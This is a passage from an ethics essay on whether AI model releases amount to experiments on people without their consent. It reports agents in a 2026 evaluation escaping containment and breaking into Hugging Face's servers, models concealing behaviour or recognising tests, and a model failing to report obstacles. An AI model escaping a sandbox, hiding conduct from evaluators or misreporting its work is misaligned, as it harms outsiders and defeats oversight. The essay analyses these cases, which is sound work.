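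The definition also needs a threshold for how serious the effects might be. Van de Poel's wording has none, but Philosophical Disquisitions adds the requirement that the technology could cause significant social change. Under this requirement, releasing a new photo filter is not an experiment but releasing the iPhone was, and critics of AI companies should probably accept that the iPhone counts.

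### Testing before release

The critics' argument is weakest when it calls AI models "untested," because developers run many tests before a launch. Microsoft, for example, first offered the new Bing to a limited group, which it regarded as the best way to make sure the system was safe. Critics can accurately object that these tests leave important effects unknown.

Some of those effects do not exist until many people use the system. A laboratory can measure how often a model invents a legal citation, but it cannot easily find out how many tired lawyers will fail to check. Other dangers are already present in the model but missed in testing, as OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o. Anthropic's statement about concealment points to a harder problem, because a test is of little use if the model behaves differently outside it. Testing can therefore fall behind the models even as it improves.

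Testing an AI model can itself cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating AI agents on hacking challenges in computer environments meant to be isolated. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* (2026) recounts how the agents got around their restrictions, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI, which called the episode a "warning shot", said the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained access to some private data and company credentials. The agents also attacked other services.

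This was an experiment in the strict sense, with set tasks, a controlled setting and a score. Yet the rules on human subjects would hardly have applied even if the government had paid for it, because OpenAI was studying its models, not the people at Hugging Face. The Code's consent requirement does not cover those people either, since it protects the subjects of an experiment and they were bystanders.

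The break-in suggests that an AI system can be dangerous even before its release. It also poses a problem for critics who only want more testing, because tests of dangerous abilities can themselves endanger outsiders. For a system that can act on its own, containment matters as much as the date of release.

### Liability as the alternative

The law mostly treats the release of a model as the sale of a product or service. Anyone the model injures can sue, and no court has to decide whether the launch was an experiment. One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to predict every effect in advance. The prospect of damages also gives the company a reason to be careful, and people buying ordinary products do not want to sign consent forms. Liability can cover harm to bystanders too. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack,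 alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable.

Liability works less well when nobody can trace the harm. Someone whose beliefs changed over months of conversation will struggle to prove that a chatbot changed them. The law can also excuse a maker for the ignorance that makes a technology experimental. The European Union's product liability directive of 2024 covers software, including AI, but it generally lets a maker escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove that defence.

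Compensation also requires someone who can pay. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. For harm on that scale, a right to sue is a poor substitute for a decision beforehand.

### The camps and the vaccines

Many people will find the comparison with Nuremberg offensive whatever its logic, because the camp doctors' victims were prisoners, many of whom died, while someone who dislikes a chatbot can close it. Critics of AI releases can reply that they are borrowing the judges' rule without accusing anyone of the defendants' crimes. Katz's reading of the judgment supports them, since he thought the judges meant the rule for ordinary research as well. Taylor uses the Code in this way, as one source of modern research ethics alongside the Belmont Report. A critic who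 needs only the rule could still cite Belmont alone and avoid the offense.

In 2021, many opponents of COVID-19 vaccines argued that the vaccines were still experimental, because US regulators had authorised them only for emergency use, and that requiring them broke the Nuremberg Code. When 117 employees of a Houston hospital system sued partly on this ground, the federal judge Lynn Hughes dismissed the case. He found that the employees were not participants in a trial and called the comparison with the concentration camps "reprehensible". He also held that the Code did not apply to a private employer. On that reasoning, it would not bind an AI company in court either, though critics of AI releases are making a mainly moral argument.

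The better answer to the vaccine opponents was that the experiment had taken place before regulators authorised the vaccines and health services offered them to everyone else. About 44,000 volunteers had joined the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine and about 30,000 had joined Moderna's. They had given informed consent, and many had received a placebo so that researchers could compare the groups.

AI companies cannot give this answer, because frontier models do not normally go through such a stage. A trial would not find every harm. The vaccine trials were too small to reveal a rare inflammation of the heart, which doctors noticed only after millions of people had been vaccinated. A general-purpose model is also harder to study than a vaccine, since it has no single outcome to measure. But researchers can look for particular harms, such as emotional dependence.

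The Belmont Report's advice to begin formal research early on radically new procedures therefore supports much of what the critics want, but it does not support the claim that every release is already a study. Such research can produce results within months. The two large Covid vaccine trials began in late July 2020, and US regulators authorised both vaccines before the end of the year. The MIT and OpenAI trial on loneliness was research of this kind, but its results came out more than two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

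## Whether the public has consented, and whether it could

Anyone who signs up for ChatGPT agrees to terms that OpenAI could cite if critics accused it of experimenting without consent. For individual users outside most of Europe, those terms are OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January. The tracking site ConductAtlas, in *OpenAI Terms of Use*, found the same text in October.

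### What users agree to

Informed consent requires disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness and freedom to leave. On disclosure, OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's output may be inaccurate, incomplete or offensive, and that they use it at their "sole risk". Its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, add that it offers alpha and beta features "to allow testing and evaluation". These terms give users fair warning that a chatbot will get facts wrong, but OpenAI does not disclose in them that it may show users different versions at random, or that some people become dependent on chatbots. OpenAI publishes much more in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, but users don't have to open one before signing up.

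Few people read the terms they agree to. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited people to join a fictitious social network whose terms included giving up a first-born child as payment. They report that 98% missed this clause and others about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Careful reading might not help much, since *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes the language of such terms as too complex for users to understand and fully consent to. Software companies leave users to make sense of the terms themselves, whereas the first point of the Nuremberg Code makes the experimenter responsible for ensuring that subjects understand what they are consenting to.

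Most adults use ChatGPT because they want to, though some have an employer or school that expects it. The legal rights they give up are more troubling. The Common Rule forbids any consent form that asks subjects to waive their legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence. OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, and has users waive jury trials and class actions. It applies the liability limits only as far as the law allows, and new users have 30 days to opt out of arbitration. Even so, these terms mostly protect the company, and an ethics board would have to reject a consent form that included them.

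OpenAI does best on freedom to leave, since users may stop at any time, a broader right than the Code gives. But they must accept the whole service or leave it, so a ChatGPT user could not refuse the flattering GPT-4o update and keep the previous version. Leaving also doesn't remove the influence of data already used to train a model. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that this requires retraining the model, and even that may leave traces. OpenAI lets users opt out of such training, but this helps only if they do so before their data is used.

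Someone who accepts the terms probably wants to use a product with familiar faults, but their acceptance is poor evidence that they have agreed to take part in an experiment.

### People who never signed up

Bystanders have not accepted any terms of service, and they have no account they could close to withdraw. Some have their data used to build AI systems. Pistilli and Trevelin describe how Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites without telling the people in them. Others are affected by how people use AI, for instance when a stranger's AI agent emails them or someone clones their voice.

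OpenAI makes users responsible for what their agents do, so an injured bystander may have someone to blame. But bystanders still can't choose beforehand whether to accept the risk, and a user can't consent on their behalf.

Companies can reply that people routinely put strangers at risk without asking. Nobody asks pedestrians for permission before a teenager learns to drive, for example. This reply is partly right, but legislators have set a minimum age, a driving test and speed limits, and in most places they require insurance. The pedestrians had some say in those rules as voters.

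### Whether anyone could consent

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that asking everybody would not help. In a September 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he called AI development unethical experimentation on human subjects and argued that it could not be anything else:

1. People can consent only to something they comprehend.
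2. Nobody can explain advanced AI systems or predict what they will do.
3. So nobody can comprehend what they would be consenting to.

Therefore nobody can consent, and the experiment can never be ethical.

The claim about prediction is partly right. Yampolskiy has argued elsewhere that anyone who could predict every decision of a smarter system would have to be as smart as the system. But people can often foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps. A beginner playing against a chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its next move.

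The claim about comprehension is too strict, because people do consent to the unknown in first-in-human drug trials. In 2006, six healthy men at a London hospital received TGN1412, an antibody that no human had taken before. The dose was 500 times lower than one that had been safe in animals, but all six suffered organ failure, though they survived. Nobody could have described that reaction in advance, but researchers can tell volunteers that a drug is new, that it may harm people even if it was safe in animals, and that something unforeseen may happen. A volunteer who understands this knows enough to consent. By the same standard, an adult can consent to trying an unpredictable AI agent on their own files.

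A volunteer in a drug trial accepts a limited risk. The worst outcome is usually the volunteer's own death, and doctors can give the drug to one person first and stop if it goes badly. Critics of releasing untested AI most fear a system that escapes human control and harms everyone, so nobody can accept that risk only for themselves.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) illustrates this with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has a stronger duty of restraint because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability in the AI case, the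 stakes are far larger, and Altman, unlike the driver, has not asked the people at risk.

The comparison of stakes is less clear than Häggström suggests, because a useful AI model also offers much more than the five minutes in the taxi example. The point about asking for consent holds whatever the odds are. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on his paper, and no such catastrophe followed. This is weak evidence that he was wrong, since the taxi would also make the jump 99 times out of 100.

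People also disagree about how much risk would be acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would tolerate for the sake of advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because the risks accumulate. At 2% each, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49%. Aaronson also can't accept even one 2% risk on behalf of someone who would accept none.

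Yampolskiy's argument therefore fails for risks that affect only the person who accepts them. His conclusion is more plausible for shared risks, but mainly because some people would refuse consent even if developers could explain their systems perfectly.

### The veto problem

If everyone must agree to a shared risk, one person can block it, however great the benefit. The Swedish philosopher Hansson (2004) gives everyday examples in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. You could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, because the fumes reach my lungs. The result would be "a society of stalemates". A rule that stopped frontier AI because one person refused would also have stopped railways and power stations.

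Dropping consent and adding up harms and benefits is no better. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, calls this the collectivist principle, which accepts a risk to one person if it brings a greater benefit to anyone at all. The principle would allow a factory to poison its neighbours as long as enough customers elsewhere gained.

Hansson looks for a rule in between. He presumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what could override it. A rule that allowed only risks that benefit the person exposed would end all car traffic, because you don't benefit from strangers' driving. But people can trade risks, for example by accepting each other's driving. Such trades could still be unfair, since a society could give one class all the dangerous jobs and leave it barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore accepts a risk only if it belongs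 to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

AI might pass this test for ordinary harms, since many people exposed to harm from other people's chatbots also use chatbots themselves. The test is harder to apply to a possible catastrophe, because nobody can show that a system works to a person's advantage without some idea of how likely it is to kill them.

Häggström accepts that informed consent doesn't suit projects that affect a whole society, but he denies that this lets AI companies go ahead without asking anyone. He argues that they would still need democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. As of August 2025, he thought neither condition had been met.

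### Research without individual consent

Medical researchers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. They may proceed without each person's consent in three situations, but they must then provide other safeguards.

Ethics boards can waive consent for a study that poses minimal risk and meets certain other conditions. Michelle Meyer thought Facebook's experiment could have qualified, and a new layout for a chatbot easily would. A frontier model meets one of the conditions, since its developer can't practicably ask everyone it might affect for consent. But no board has found the risk minimal, and such a finding would be hard to reconcile with the model's risks if its developer warns investors of catastrophe.

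Since 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed some emergency trials without consent, because doctors can't ask an unconscious patient. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer that patient a prospect of direct benefit. The researchers must consult the communities where they will work, announce their plans and later publish the results. They also need an ethics board's approval and an independent committee to monitor the data, and they must tell patients or relatives as soon as they can, so that the patient can leave the trial. In the 2000s, a trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme offered bracelets to local people who didn't want ambulance crews to enroll them. AI companies partly meet the disclosure requirement by publishing test results, but they don't normally consult communities or have an independent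 committee monitor the data. Most people affected by a launch are also able to answer a request for consent, unlike the patients in these trials.

Some trials randomize whole communities because the treatment can't be limited to individuals. Researchers in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them worse at spreading dengue, in 12 of 24 areas chosen at random. Residents could not opt out of the mosquitoes. *Efficacy of Wolbachia-Infected Mosquito Deployments for the Control of Dengue* (Utarini et al., 2021) reports that the leaders of 37 urban villages consented after a public information campaign. Patients in the clinical part of the study also consented individually. Dengue was 77% less common in the treated areas. This is probably the best medical precedent for an AI release, because both the risk and the benefit were collective. Unlike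 this trial, however, AI launches normally have no community leaders who can refuse them, no prior approval from an ethics committee, and no untreated areas to show whether the intervention works.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

The textbook authors Martin and Schinzinger tried to make informed consent workable by letting a representative group consent for everyone in a similar position. Van de Poel asks whether that group would have to be unanimous. If so, one member could again veto the technology, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the result is still informed consent. He also notes that for a really new technology, the information a rational person would want may not exist.

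So he starts from the broader principles behind the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule. (He found no specific obligations of justice in the Code.) His sixteen conditions fall into four groups:

- **Avoiding harm (1–7).** Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first. Monitor the experiment while protecting privacy, and be able and willing to change or stop it. Contain risks, scale up deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology, and do not undermine society's resilience.
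- **Doing good (8–9).** Have reason to expect social benefits, and make clear who is responsible for what.
- **Respecting autonomy (10–13).** Inform the subjects, get approval from democratically legitimate bodies, let the subjects influence the experiment, and let them withdraw.
- **Justice (14–16).** Protect vulnerable people or leave them out, share hazards and benefits fairly, and reverse harm or else compensate for it.

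Conditions 10 to 13 take the place of individual consent. The main change is in condition 11, where collective approval replaces each person's signature.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, does fairly well on avoiding harm. OpenAI tested the model before release and reported bad results as well as good ones in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), including two tests in which the model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Testing may be getting less informative, because the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, records more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests, which suggests some willingness to stop. For scaling up, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model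 moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Lock-in and resilience depend more on the whole industry than on one model.

It is reasonable to expect benefits from a model that people pay to use. Responsibility is clear in theory, but OpenAI leaves the supervision of agents to their users, who know much less about the model than the company does.

The release does worst on autonomy. Users can find the system card if they look for it, but most bystanders will never hear of it. No legislature approved the launch. The US government has a voluntary framework for examining top models before release, which Lawfare described in October 2026 as a de facto licensing system. An elected government runs the framework, so it counts for something as public consent. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it, so voters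 can't judge the approvals given in their name.

Users can influence ChatGPT by rating answers, though only individually. They can easily withdraw their consent, which is mostly impossible for bystanders. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy also depends on people being able to revoke consent, and proposes letting members of the public raise problems collectively after a launch.

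There is little evidence on justice. OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 and requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but these rules don't protect an adult in a mental-health crisis. Its liability limit would leave many injured users with little compensation. Bystanders never agreed to that limit, so they may be better able to sue.

Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, so missing one doesn't by itself make a release wrong. But this release fell short mainly on the conditions meant to replace individual consent, and a company that can't ask everyone has more reason to meet those.

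### Majorities and minorities

With collective approval, a majority could vote itself the benefits of a technology and leave a minority with the harm. Office workers, for example, might approve a model that makes their jobs easier and puts illustrators out of work. Van de Poel calls this the tyranny of the majority. He answers that approval is only one of several conditions. The minority must also be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and the conditions on justice protect vulnerable people and require a fair distribution of hazards and benefits.

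This answer works well for illustrators, whom a government could compensate or retrain, but not for a catastrophe. Nobody can withdraw from a risk to the whole species, and if a project had to stop whenever someone wanted to withdraw, each person would again have a veto. Compensation is useless if nobody is left to receive it. A national vote also excludes foreigners who bear the same risk, which is a good reason for the multinational approval that George Annas proposes.

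### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to writing the critics' demand into law. Articles 60 and 61 apply when a company wants to test certain high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, on people in real conditions before putting the systems on the market. The company must submit a plan to a public authority for approval and obtain each subject's informed consent, with an exception for some police uses. It has to explain the purpose and length of the test, and the subject's right to refuse, to leave at any time and to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded. A test can normally last up to six months, with one extension of the same length.

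The consent rule does not apply once the product is on the market. An employer can then use the same software on a million applicants without their consent, though it will have to inform them. In medicine, by contrast, patients consent to approved drugs too. The rule also does not cover the release of a general-purpose chatbot, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use.

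The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The postponement did not cover the testing rules, which are in a separate chapter, so they have presumably applied since 2 August 2026.

### Polls

Opinion polls are the nearest thing to asking everyone. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. This doesn't amount to a refusal of consent, because the respondents gave an opinion about speed in general, without a description of any particular model or its risks. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want the next version of ChatGPT. A poll also has no authority to bind anyone, including the people asked.

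*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a theoretical study of collective decisions, treats collective consent as a judgment about a definite set of options. Society rules out some and tolerates the rest, and each option it tolerates must have enough support. How much is enough depends on the case. The AP-NORC poll did not offer such a set of options, and even if it had, a legitimate body would still need to act on the answers.

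For the same reasons, a poll in favour of AI would not have given the companies permission. But the actual result makes it hard for them to claim that the public has tacitly agreed to the current pace.
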